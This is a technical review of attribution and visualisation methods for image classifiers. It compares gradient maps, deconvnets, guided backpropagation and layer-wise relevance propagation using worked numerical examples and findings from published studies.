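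Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) combined strongest activations with occlusion in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, one with a square patch where it lowered the activation most and the other with a patch where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. They were right 67% of the time when shown nine synthesised examples, and about as often when shown nine photographs. Without examples they were right 60% of the time, and always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given 63%. The examples therefore did little to help people identify which part of a photograph the unit depended on, which is what Zeiler and Fergus wanted their projections to show.

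Even the higher scores in the two-photograph test may overstate how well the method works. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test but replaced the strongest images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which should have been almost useless. Participants still scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another. They could rule out an answer by looking at the weakest images, without knowing what the unit responds to. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between photographs and synthesised pictures. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single strong example and no weak ones, participants still scored higher with photographs (73%) than with synthesised pictures (about 65%).

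Colin and colleagues designed two tests that don't allow this shortcut. Participants saw nine strongly activating photographs with heatmaps, along with a synthesised picture, and either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The networks were six vision transformers, a newer design that relates image patches to one another by attention instead of convolution. The features were directions that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from combinations of units, rather than single units. On a scale where 50 is chance, the networks' median scores for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, so strong examples do help people predict where a feature will respond. But people were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, the network with the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between people's descriptions.

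## Gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation compared

A month after Zeiler and Fergus presented their projections, Simonyan and colleagues proposed computing the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, a simpler way to trace a network's output back to its input. They also showed that the deconvnet computes nearly the same thing. The two methods differ mainly in how they pass a signal back through a ReLU, but this greatly affects what the resulting images look like and what they can explain.

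### The gradient map

For a linear classifier, the score of class c for an image I is S_c(I) = w_c·I + b_c, and the size of each weight shows how strongly the score depends on that pixel. A convolutional network isn't linear, so Simonyan and colleagues approximated it near a particular image I₀ with a first-order Taylor expansion, the straight-line approximation from calculus:

S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I = I₀

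The derivatives in w take the place of the weights. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative changes the score a lot, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. The expansion doesn't imply that they do. It is reliable only for small changes to the image, as the small example network showed.

A colour photograph has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|, where w_ijk is the derivative for channel k of the pixel in row i and column j. If the derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the map shows 0.7. The map marks pixels that affect the score but doesn't show whether brightening them would raise or lower it. For the pictures in their paper, they averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

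Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to find objects. Their network had learned from labels that name the object in a photograph but don't give its position. They treated the 5% of pixels with the largest map values as samples of the object and the 30% with the smallest as samples of the background. GraphCut, a segmentation method, then used the colours of these samples to divide the whole photograph into object and background. They needed this step because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. They drew a box around the largest connected region of the object and repeated the procedure for each of the five most probable classes.

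In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this method had a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner, a supervised method, had 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the year before, which was also fully supervised but used older image features, had 50.0%. So the gradient map contains information about where the object is, although the colour segmentation also contributed.

### Where the deconvnet and the gradient differ

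Simonyan and colleagues compared the backward steps of the gradient and deconvnet methods for each kind of layer. Let f be the activation to be visualised, X_n the input to layer n, and R_n the deconvnet's reconstruction of that input.

At a convolution with filter K, the gradient is ∂f/∂X_n = ∂f/∂X_{n+1} ∗ K̂, where K̂ is the flipped filter. The deconvnet computes R_n = R_{n+1} ∗ K̂, which is the same operation. At max pooling, the whole derivative goes to the position of the largest value, which is the one stored in the deconvnet's switch. At a ReLU the two rules are different:

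Gradient: ∂f/∂X_n = ∂f/∂X_{n+1} · 1(X_n > 0)

Deconvnet: R_n = R_{n+1} · 1(R_{n+1} > 0)

Here 1(…) equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The gradient stops at any unit whose input was negative in the forward pass. The deconvnet instead blocks the backward signal wherever that signal is negative, regardless of the unit's input in the forward pass.

In the five-pixel network, the deconvnet's projection of p1 for image A is the gradient multiplied by the activation, which is 2. The methods differ only for the second-layer unit, whose gradient is what the deconvnet would have given without its ReLU.

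Simonyan and colleagues called the ReLU rules "slightly different" and concluded that gradient methods generalise the deconvnet, because a gradient can be computed for any unit, including a class score in a fully connected layer. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this difference changes the pictures a great deal. Gradient maps were blurry but concentrated on the object, while deconvnet pictures reproduced edges and shapes across much of the image.

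### Guided backpropagation

The deconvnet also needs the switches from max pooling, which not every network has. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) replaced the pooling layers with convolutions that move two positions at a time, so their network had no switches. Its top-1 error on ImageNet was 41.2%, close to the 40.7% of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network, with about a sixth of the parameters.

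Springenberg and colleagues first tried the deconvnet without pooling switches, using no photograph. This gave clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognisable structure for higher layers. They explained that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, which a fixed picture can show, while a unit in a high layer responds to many different images. A picture of a high-layer unit therefore has to be tied to a particular photograph.

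Guided backpropagation uses the ReLUs to make the visualisation depend on the input image. It combines the gradient's mask, which passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass, with the deconvnet's, which passes the signal only if the signal itself is positive.

The three rules are easy to compare on the small network, where f = 4·h1 − h2 + 2·h3 and the input is (2, 1). The signals reaching the hidden units from above are 4, −1 and 2, and h3 was inactive in the forward pass.

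| Method | Signal passes if | Signals after the ReLUs | Result at the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | forward input is positive | (4, −1, 0) | (3, −5) |
| Deconvnet | backward signal is positive | (4, 0, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (4, 0, 0) | (4, −4) |

Only the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small change. Raising x1 by 0.1 raises f by 0.3, whereas the deconvnet would predict a rise of 0.2 and guided backpropagation a rise of 0.4. Both also omit h2, the unit that lowers the score. The deconvnet includes a contribution from h3 even though h3 was inactive. Because this network has no pooling, the deconvnet's calculation does not depend on the input, and it gives (2, −2) for every image.

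To compare the methods with and without switches, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the stride of 2 in their trained network with 2 by 2 max pooling. Guided backpropagation gave equally good pictures either way. The deconvnet failed completely without switches, and even with them its pictures of the highest layers were much less clear. Because training without pooling could have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max pooling, and guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures. They judged the pictures by eye, and the paper shows four photographs for each comparison.

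Grün and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures of the methods they tried, and described this as progress. They compared four networks and noticed that those with lower error rates gave more sharply focused pictures. However, a sharp picture does not necessarily show which pixels led to the classification, and none of these comparisons tested whether the highlighted pixels had done so.

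### Why the sharper pictures explain less

An explanation of a decision should depend on which class is being explained. Suppose the small network has a second output, g = h1 − 5·h2, which is −14 for the same input. The gradient of g is (−4, −6), quite different from the (3, −5) for f. But the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both give (1, −1) for g, which after the usual rescaling for display is the same picture as the (2, −2) and (4, −4) they gave for f. This happens because the two outputs differ mostly in how strongly h2 lowers them, and the backward ReLU has removed h2 from both pictures.

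Real networks have many more units, so the pictures for different categories need not match exactly, but people still find them hard to tell apart. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tested this with photographs that contained objects from exactly two categories. It made a picture for each category and asked people which category the picture was meant to show. They were right for 53.33% of deconvnet pictures and 44.44% of guided backpropagation pictures, although the guided backpropagation pictures looked better.

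In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argued that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet partly reconstruct the input image, whichever class is being explained. If so, the pictures are easy to recognise because they resemble the original photograph.

### How a network with random weights can return the image

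The core of the argument is a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. Every weight is drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. With enough filters, guided backpropagation for any class gives approximately the input image, up to scale. The gradient gives random noise, as does the deconvnet if the network has no pooling.

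An image patch of two pixels, (3, 0), shows why. Suppose many filters are split equally among four kinds, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each receives a backward signal of 1 or −1 at random. The first two kinds give a positive result on this patch, so their units are active, while the units of the other two kinds are inactive.

- Guided backpropagation keeps only active units with positive signals. Their filters are (1, 1) and (1, −1) in about equal numbers, and the average is (1, 0), which points in the same direction as the patch.
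- The gradient keeps the same active units, but with signals of both signs, so copies of each filter cancel and leave only random remainders.
- The deconvnet keeps positive signals at all four kinds of unit, and the four filters average to (0, 0).

Both masks are therefore necessary. The forward mask selects filters that resemble the patch, and the backward ReLU stops them from cancelling. Nie and colleagues calculated the average for normally distributed weights. For a patch y and a random filter w whose weights have standard deviation c,

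E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

The right-hand side is the patch itself, rescaled. Adding up the overlapping patches then gives back the image, if all patches have about the same length ‖y‖ and we ignore the borders. Patches in a real photograph differ greatly in contrast, so the result would be the photograph with its contrast evened out.

Local connections matter because the average converges only with enough filters, and the number needed grows with the number of weights in each filter. Nie and colleagues estimated that filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours require at most a few thousand for an error below 0.1. A fully connected network needs far more hidden units because each one has a weight for every pixel value in the image. In their test on images of 64 by 64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units still gave a worse picture than a convolutional network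 with 64 filters.

With max pooling, the deconvnet also starts to return the image. The switches send the signal only to the unit that had the largest value in each pooling region, and that unit was probably active, so they have much the same effect as the forward mask. The match isn't perfect because a region may contain no active units, or several, of which pooling keeps only one. Nie and colleagues suggested that this mismatch might cause the texture-like artefacts often visible in deconvnet pictures.

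Their experiments with random weights agreed with the theory. In a random convolutional network with one hidden layer of 256 filters, only guided backpropagation gave a recognisable picture of a tabby cat. After they added max pooling, the deconvnet did too. In an untrained VGG-16, a much deeper network, both methods reproduced fine details of the photograph, while the gradient map was noise. Because these networks were untrained, the pictures can't be evidence that they had learned anything about cats.

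### Does the argument carry over to trained networks?

The theorem assumes random weights, so Nie and colleagues extended the argument to trained weights informally. Trained first-layer filters mostly detect edges, so patches without edges activate few units and disappear from the visualisation. Higher layers filter out more patches. The visualisation therefore recovers only part of the image and resembles the output of an edge detector with some of the background removed.

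To explain why this filtering should be the same for every class, they compared the weights of two randomly chosen units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found nearly identical histograms. They concluded that the backward signals from any two units in the layer would produce nearly the same picture. I think this is the weakest step in the argument, because two units can have the same histogram of weights while connecting strongly to completely different features.

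The evidence about trained networks therefore comes from experiments. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues made pictures for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the pictures. In the trained VGG-16, this distance was much larger for gradient maps than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same. Giving the fully connected layers random weights also had little effect on the guided backpropagation pictures.

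These results are good evidence that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation are insensitive to the class, but weaker evidence in favour of the gradient map. Gradient maps for different classes were also far apart in the untrained VGG-16, which had not learned any classes. A large distance therefore shows only that the map depends on the chosen output, and the map may still highlight the wrong pixels.

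Nie and colleagues also called the recovered image unrelated to the network's decision. That seems too strong for a trained network, since training determines which patches survive. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proves a similar recovery theorem under milder assumptions. The random weights need not follow a normal distribution, only one that favours no direction, and the theorem also covers one of LRP's rules. But Zheng and colleagues interpret the pictures as the input information that the network uses in its decision, rather than as a score for each pixel. However, if two competing classes produce the same picture, it can't explain why one scored higher.

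Other researchers tried to keep the sharpness and restore the dependence on the class. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) proposed RectGrad, which passes a signal back only where its product with the activation exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, this is equivalent to multiplying the guided backpropagation result by the input and keeping the positive values. Higher thresholds remove more of the background. The paper reports that RectGrad responds to the class in adversarial tests like the one with the panda. But *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that RectGrad pictures, like those of the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, hardly depend on the weights of the later layers.

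### How much comes from the switches and masks

Mahendran and Vedaldi had reached a similar conclusion two years before Nie and colleagues, by experiment rather than proof. They pointed out that a backward pass takes as input both the choice of unit to visualise and what the forward pass recorded about the photograph. This record consists of the pooling switches and, for the gradient and guided backpropagation, the masks that show which ReLUs were active.

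To separate the two, they kept the switches and masks recorded from one photograph and changed only the starting point, using the most active unit, then another unit chosen at random, and finally a random positive mixture of all units in the layer. The pictures barely changed, especially for the deeper layers, so most of what appeared in them had come from the photograph through the switches and masks.

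This makes Zeiler and Fergus's projections less reliable as pictures of individual features. They chose photographs that strongly activated each feature, so the photographs were already informative before they applied the deconvnet. The pattern's position is also partly determined in advance, because a projection can't extend beyond the part of the image that its unit depends on. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that much of the apparent localisation came from this limit, which remains even when the backward pass uses random filters. Activation maximisation avoids the problem because it starts from noise instead of a photograph.

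They also measured how much information the switches and masks contain by training a second network to reconstruct the photograph from the first network's output together with the switches, the masks or both. The error with the switches alone was 64% of the error with the masks alone, and the error with both was 54%. The switches therefore preserve more of the photograph than the masks do. But the second network was trained to make the best use of this information, so these figures don't measure how much of a deconvnet picture is due to the switches.

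Mahendran and Vedaldi compared eight versions of the backward pass, combining four ways of treating the ReLU with two ways of unpooling. Placing each value at the centre of its pooling region, instead of at the position recorded by the switches, made the pictures only slightly less clear. Removing the backward ReLU made the edges disappear completely. Guided backpropagation without switches was arguably crisper than the deconvnet with them, consistent with Springenberg and colleagues' findings.

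The switches record where the largest values were and the masks record which units were active, but neither records how strongly a unit responded. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared this information to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phase determines where each wave's peaks lie, and the amplitude is the wave's strength. A photograph's outlines remain recognisable if one keeps the phases and replaces the amplitudes with random numbers. Similarly, a backward pass can start from an arbitrary signal and still produce the object's edges.

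Mahendran and Vedaldi's gradient maps also changed little when they chose a different unit, which conflicts with Nie and colleagues' result. This may be because Mahendran and Vedaldi looked at which part of the photograph stood out, while Nie and colleagues computed distances between whole maps. Two noisy maps can cover the same object and still differ at almost every pixel. If so, changing the class changes a gradient map's values more than it changes the region the map highlights.

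### What the pictures are still useful for

A heatmap that doesn't distinguish between classes can still help separate an object from its background. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-marked objects, using a colour segmentation method similar to that of Simonyan and colleagues. The table gives the overlap between the predicted and true object regions, as a percentage of the area the two cover together. AlexNet is the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues.

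| Starting heatmap | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 57.07 | 56.33 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.57 | 56.25 |
| Deconvnet | 48.26 | 48.16 |
| The same blurred spot for every photograph | 46.27 | 46.27 |

The deconvnet scored barely higher than a blurred spot that ignores the photograph and the network. The gradient map did at least as well as guided backpropagation despite being much less sharp, perhaps because sharp outlines leave holes in the middle of the object. The gradient map also came close to the 57.3 of an earlier method that used far more detailed training labels. The networks had trained on fewer than half of the object categories, which suggests that the maps pick out foreground objects in general. The spot's score of 46.27 shows how much the colour segmentation can achieve by itself, and the same caution applies to Simonyan and colleagues' localisation result.

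Class information can also come from a separate method. *Grad-CAM* weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by the gradient of the class score, which gives a coarse map of where the evidence for that class is. Combining this map with guided backpropagation adds fine detail. People identified the right category from the combined pictures 61.23% of the time, up from 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Combining Grad-CAM with the deconvnet also gave 61.23%. A shorter paper on the method, *Grad-CAM* (2016), compared the pictures with the effect of covering patches of the image. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.168 for guided backpropagation alone to 0.261 for the combination, which is still weak agreement.

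*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes gradient and activation maps as useful for quick inspection and debugging because they need only a few backward passes, but notes that a pixel's local effect on the score doesn't show that the pixel is sufficient evidence for the decision. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists high resolution as the main strength of the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, and notes that they don't discriminate between classes.

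Researchers still use guided backpropagation to explain individual decisions. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity and treats the result as the relevance of each part of the signal to the network's score. Nie and colleagues tested photographs, so their results don't show that this interpretation is wrong for heart recordings. But a guided backpropagation image that highlights the parts of a heartbeat a cardiologist would look at could also come from partial recovery of the signal. A simple check would be to produce the image for a different diagnosis and see whether it changes.

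## How layer-wise relevance propagation divides up a score

The gradient shows how a class score would change if the pixels changed. LRP tries to account for the score the network actually produced. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) set out to write a classifier's output f(x) for an image x as a sum with one term for each pixel:

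f(x) ≈ Σ_d R_d

R_d is the relevance of pixel d. It is positive if the pixel is evidence for the class and negative if the pixel is evidence against it. Bach and colleagues assumed that f(x) is positive when the classifier detects the class and negative when it doesn't. Zero is then the point of greatest uncertainty, and the relevances explain how far the output is from zero.

Relevance differs from a gradient. For a linear classifier, f(x) = Σ_p w_p·x_p, the natural relevance of pixel p is w_p·x_p, which depends on the image, while the gradient is w_p, which is the same for every image. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compared the two kinds of heatmap on a photograph of a scooter. The LRP heatmap highlighted the scooter, while the gradient map highlighted parts of the empty street, where adding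 scooter-like shapes would have raised the score.

Bach and colleagues also considered a more direct way to get such a sum. It takes a similar image x₀ with f(x₀) = 0 and uses a first-order Taylor expansion around it, so that each pixel's relevance is its difference from the same pixel in x₀ multiplied by the derivative at x₀. Unlike LRP, this method needs a second image, and a suitable one is hard to find. A search near the original may end at an image that people can't distinguish from it, which makes the comparison uninformative. Moving in a straight line towards an image of another class is likely to produce something unlike any real photograph.

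### What conservation requires

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints and left the exact algorithm open. The main constraint is conservation, which means that relevance has the same total in every layer, from the output down to the pixels:

f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_d R_d

Here j runs over the units of one layer and i over the units of the layer below. Relevance moves down the network's connections in amounts called messages. If R_{i←j} is the message from unit j to unit i below it, the messages have to satisfy two equations:

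Σ_i R_{i←j} = R_j

R_i = Σ_j R_{i←j}

In the first equation, unit j passes on exactly the relevance it has. The second defines the relevance of unit i as the sum of the messages it receives. The messages between two layers therefore add up to the total relevance of each layer, so the two totals are equal. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) compares this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out. It also notes that Landecker and colleagues had already used this kind of propagation to explain the predictions of hierarchical networks.

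Many heatmaps satisfy conservation, and some are useless. Bach and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that adds up one term per input, plus a bias. Suppose we divide its output, f(x), among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their terms. The relevances add up to f(x), but they all have the same sign as f(x), so no input can count as evidence against the decision.

The small network from the first section, f = 4·h1 − h2 + 2·h3, shows the problem. For the input (2, 1), its score of 1 is the sum of 6 from x1 and −5 from x2. Dividing the score by absolute size gives relevances of 6/11 and 5/11. This makes x2 look like evidence for the class even though it lowers the score. Using the terms themselves, 6 and −5, also satisfies conservation and is much more sensible. (If there is a bias, Bach and colleagues' version of this division shares it equally among the inputs.)

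"On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation" suggests that further constraints could rule out bad solutions. For example, if two inputs both contribute positively to a unit with positive relevance, the one that contributes more should receive at least as much relevance. But the paper's own example of a bad solution passes this test, because the test doesn't cover negative contributions. The quality of an LRP heatmap therefore depends mostly on the rule for computing the messages.

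### The basic rule

In the forward pass, unit i contributes z_ij = x_i·w_ij to unit j. Unit j adds up these contributions and its bias b_j to get z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j, then applies the nonlinear function.

If unit j were the output of a linear network without a bias, its relevance would be the sum of the contributions, and each message could simply equal z_ij. With a nonlinear function the contributions no longer add up to the unit's output. Bach and colleagues argued that they still measure the inputs' relative importance for functions like the ReLU, which is zero at zero and never decreases. They therefore divided the unit's relevance in the same proportions as its input:

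R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j)·R_j

This is the basic rule, now usually called LRP-0. If an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the unit's total, the input gets relevance of the opposite sign to R_j.

A bias makes conservation inexact. Adding up the messages from unit j gives

Σ_i R_{i←j} = R_j·(1 − b_j/z_j)

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 4, contributions of 2 and −1, and a bias of 1, so that z_j = 2. Its messages are 4 and −2, which add up to 2, and the bias absorbs the other 2. A negative bias can instead increase the total passed on. With contributions of 2 and 1 and a bias of −1, z_j is again 2, but the messages are 4 and 2, so the unit receives 4 and passes on 6. Bach and colleagues noted that one can redistribute the difference among the inputs if necessary.

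Small values of z_j cause a different problem: the factors by which the rule multiplies a unit's relevance grow without limit as z_j approaches zero. For example, if a unit has no bias and its contributions are 2 and −1.99, z_j is 0.01. The rule then multiplies the unit's relevance by 200 for one input and by −199 for the other.

In a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 in every layer, R_j shrinks along with z_j, so the messages stay finite, but they can still be much larger than the relevance they came from. For example, if the derivative of the score with respect to this unit is 4, the unit's relevance is 0.04 and its messages are 8 and −7.96. A slight change to the image could push z_j below zero, which would switch the unit off and remove both messages. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) measured this kind of instability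 in VGG-16. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 heatmap by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules tested.

### The epsilon and alpha-beta rules

Bach and colleagues proposed two ways to control these large messages. LRP-epsilon moves the denominator away from zero by a fixed amount ε:

R_{i←j} = z_ij / (z_j + ε)·R_j if z_j ≥ 0

R_{i←j} = z_ij / (z_j − ε)·R_j if z_j < 0

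With ε = 1, the messages of 8 and −7.96 shrink to about 0.079 and −0.079, but relevance disappears. A unit without a bias passes on only the fraction |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε) of its relevance, so units with a small total lose most of theirs. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) lists LRP-epsilon among the few LRP rules that fail even a looser form of conservation, in which every unit of a layer may multiply its relevance by the same constant.

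LRP-alpha-beta treats positive and negative contributions separately:

R_{i←j} = (α·z_ij⁺/z_j⁺ + β·z_ij⁻/z_j⁻)·R_j, with α + β = 1

Here z_ij⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z_j⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions, including the bias if that is positive. The terms with a minus sign are defined in the same way for negative values. Positive and negative contributions can't cancel in these denominators, so large contributions are never divided by a small number. With α = 2 and β = −1, the unit with a relevance of 0.04 sends messages of 0.08 and −0.04.

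The choice of β determines how much negative evidence a heatmap can show. When β is −1, each unit that has both kinds of input sends twice as much relevance with its own sign as with the opposite sign. Bach and colleagues also used α = β = ½ to illustrate the effect of biases. That setting is a poor choice for heatmaps because it gives negative contributions relevance of the same sign as positive ones, as in their own counterexample. Later papers often put a minus sign in front of β and require α − β = 1, so α = 2, β = −1 becomes α = 2, β = 1. Samek and colleagues recommended this setting in 2016 because it produces sharp heatmaps and works well for a wide range of networks.

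### The complete backward pass

Once a rule has been chosen, the procedure is the same for all of them:

1. Run the network on the image and store the output of every unit.
2. Set the relevance of the chosen class to its score before the softmax, and that of every other class to zero.
3. Starting at the top, compute the messages from each layer to the one below, and add up the messages that each lower unit receives.
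4. At the pixels, add the relevances of the three colour channels and display the totals as a heatmap.

LRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Bach and colleagues stressed that its rules don't use derivatives, so they also work for units whose nonlinear function has no derivative. The rules cover pooling as a special case, but normalisation layers need an approximation. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* page notes that LRP can produce a heatmap for any class, including one the network did not predict.

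The table shows the results for the small network, whose score is 1. The z-plus rule is LRP-alpha-beta with α = 1 and β = 0.

| Rule | Relevance of h1, h2, h3 | Relevance of x1, x2 | Sum over the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, −3, 0 | 6, −5 | 1 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 1 | 2, −1.5, 0 | 1.25, −1.375 | −0.125 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 2, −1, 0 | 8/3, −8/3 | 0 |
| z-plus | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

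For LRP-0, the contributions to the output are 4·1 = 4 from h1, −3 from h2 and 0 from h3. They add up to the score of 1, so they are also the relevances of the hidden units. Unit h1 computed 2 − 1 = 1, so its relevance of 4 splits into 8 for x1 and −4 for x2. Unit h2 computed 2 + 1 = 3, so its relevance of −3 splits into −2 for x1 and −1 for x2. The totals are 6 for x1 and −5 for x2.

These are the same numbers that gradient times input gives, and Gibaru and Nyiri confirm that LRP-0 and gradient times input agree on any network built from ReLU and max-pooling units. For the networks in this report's examples, LRP therefore differs from gradient times input only when it uses the other rules.

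With ε = 1, the output and h1 each pass on half of their relevance, and h2 passes on three quarters. Because h1's relevance is positive and h2's is negative, these unequal losses make the total negative even though the score is positive. The effect is extreme because ε is as large as the sums it is meant to stabilise. With ε = 0.01, the relevances are 5.87 and −4.91, which add up to 0.96.

### Why alpha-beta can fail to conserve relevance

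In the alpha-beta row, the hidden relevances still add up to 1, and the error arises one layer further down. Unit h1 has one positive and one negative input, so it passes on 2·2 = 4 to x1 and −1·2 = −2 to x2, which add up to its relevance of 2. Unit h2 has a relevance of −1, but both its inputs are positive, so neither receives a β share. The rule multiplies the relevance by α = 2 and passes on −4/3 and −2/3, which add up to −2 instead of −1. The input relevances therefore add up to 0 instead of the score of 1.

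*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), by Gibaru and Nyiri, states that LRP-alpha-beta guarantees conservation when α + β = 1. Their 2026 paper adds the condition that every unit must have both positive and negative contributions, which they say the literature had left implicit. If a unit has only one kind, their corrected rule gives all of its relevance to that kind. In the small network, h2 then passes on −2/3 and −1/3, and the final relevances are 10/3 and −7/3, which add up to 1 again.

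A unit in a large network may have thousands of inputs, so cases like h2 should be less common there than in a network with two inputs. But rescaling a heatmap for display hides the error, so the only way to notice it is to add up the relevances.

Even exact conservation doesn't guarantee that relevance goes to the right inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that, under certain rules, an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. For example, a network could have two hidden units, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x2, and the output h1 − h2. For positive inputs, the output equals x1, so x2 has no effect. With x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the z-plus rule drops the negative contribution of h2 and gives the whole score of 2 to h1. It then divides this into 4/3 for x1 and 2/3 for x2, which conserves the total but gives a third of it to an input with no effect. LRP-0 gives 2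 to x1 and 0 to x2.

### Bag-of-words classifiers

Bach and colleagues designed LRP for other classifiers as well as neural networks, and applied it to bag-of-words classifiers, which were still common in 2015. These use a fixed vocabulary of small local patterns, called visual words, and describe an image by how strongly each one occurs in it. A support vector machine then classifies the image by comparing this description with those of training examples.

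The explanation follows these steps in reverse. It first divides the score among the visual words. This division is exact for some ways of comparing images and needs a Taylor approximation for others. It then divides each word's relevance among the image regions in proportion to how much they contributed to that word, and spreads each region's relevance evenly over its pixels. A word that doesn't occur in the image can still affect the score, so the method divides its relevance equally among all regions.

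In heatmaps for photographs from PASCAL VOC 2009, blue sky received positive relevance for "airplane", while the planes' tails consistently received negative relevance. For "cat", wood and plaster with a fur-like texture received positive relevance. These heatmaps may be good explanations even though they would be poor outlines of the objects, because a classifier trained on whole images can use the background.

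### Blank space as evidence in handwritten digits

Heatmaps for digits are easier to check by eye, because people know what distinguishes one digit from another. Bach and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,296 units each on handwritten digits, shifting the digits by up to four pixels so that the networks had to rely on shape more than position. They used LRP-0 for the heatmaps because relevance would have been lost with a stabiliser, particularly when explaining a class other than the correct one.

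In a handwritten 4, the blank space at the top received strong positive relevance for the class "4" and negative relevance for "9", since a 9 would have a stroke there closing the loop. In a 3, the middle stroke was evidence for both "3" and "8", but the gaps on the left supported "3" and counted against "8". Networks with ReLUs and networks with hyperbolic tangent units produced similar heatmaps. A network with 97.0% accuracy after a short training run spread its relevance over larger areas than one that had trained a hundred times longer and reached 99.2%.

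These explanations are sensible, and Bach and colleagues supported them with a test that flipped the most relevant pixels, but they depend on how the pixels are coded. Under all the rules above, an input of zero contributes nothing and so receives no relevance. Blank pixels could count as evidence only because Bach and colleagues had coded white as −1 and black as 1, partly to encourage the networks to use both. Coding white as 0 and black as 2, and adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate, would leave the network's outputs exactly the same but give the blank space zero relevance. The biases would account for the difference.

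An earlier experiment used a smaller network trained without shifting the digits. Its heatmaps for a given class often gave high relevance to pixels where that class has more ink than other classes in the training set, even when the image showed a different digit. In the heatmap for class 6 on an image of a 2, for example, the lower part of the digit received positive relevance, but the arc at the top, which a 6 doesn't have, received enough negative relevance to make the score for 6 negative.

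### Photographs

For photographs, Bach and colleagues used a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. They compared LRP-epsilon at ε = 0.01, LRP-epsilon at ε = 100, and LRP-alpha-beta at α = 2 and β = −1.

The heatmaps for a rooster highlighted its comb and some of its feathers. For a black widow spider, they highlighted the red markings, parts of the legs and, more surprisingly, the head. An espresso cup received relevance along its rim and handle, but the sweets beside it received little. For a tabby cat, the heatmaps highlighted both the fur and the road surface under the animal, which had a similar colour and texture. The bag-of-words classifier had made a similar association with wood and plaster.

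The three settings produced different heatmaps for the same decision. Those made with ε = 0.01 had the finest grain and the most negative relevance, while those made with ε = 100 were coarser and had less negative relevance. The damping factor explains part of this difference. A unit whose inputs add up to 1 keeps 99% of its relevance when ε is 0.01, but only about 1% when ε is 100. At ε = 100, a unit whose inputs add up to 1,000 still keeps 91%.

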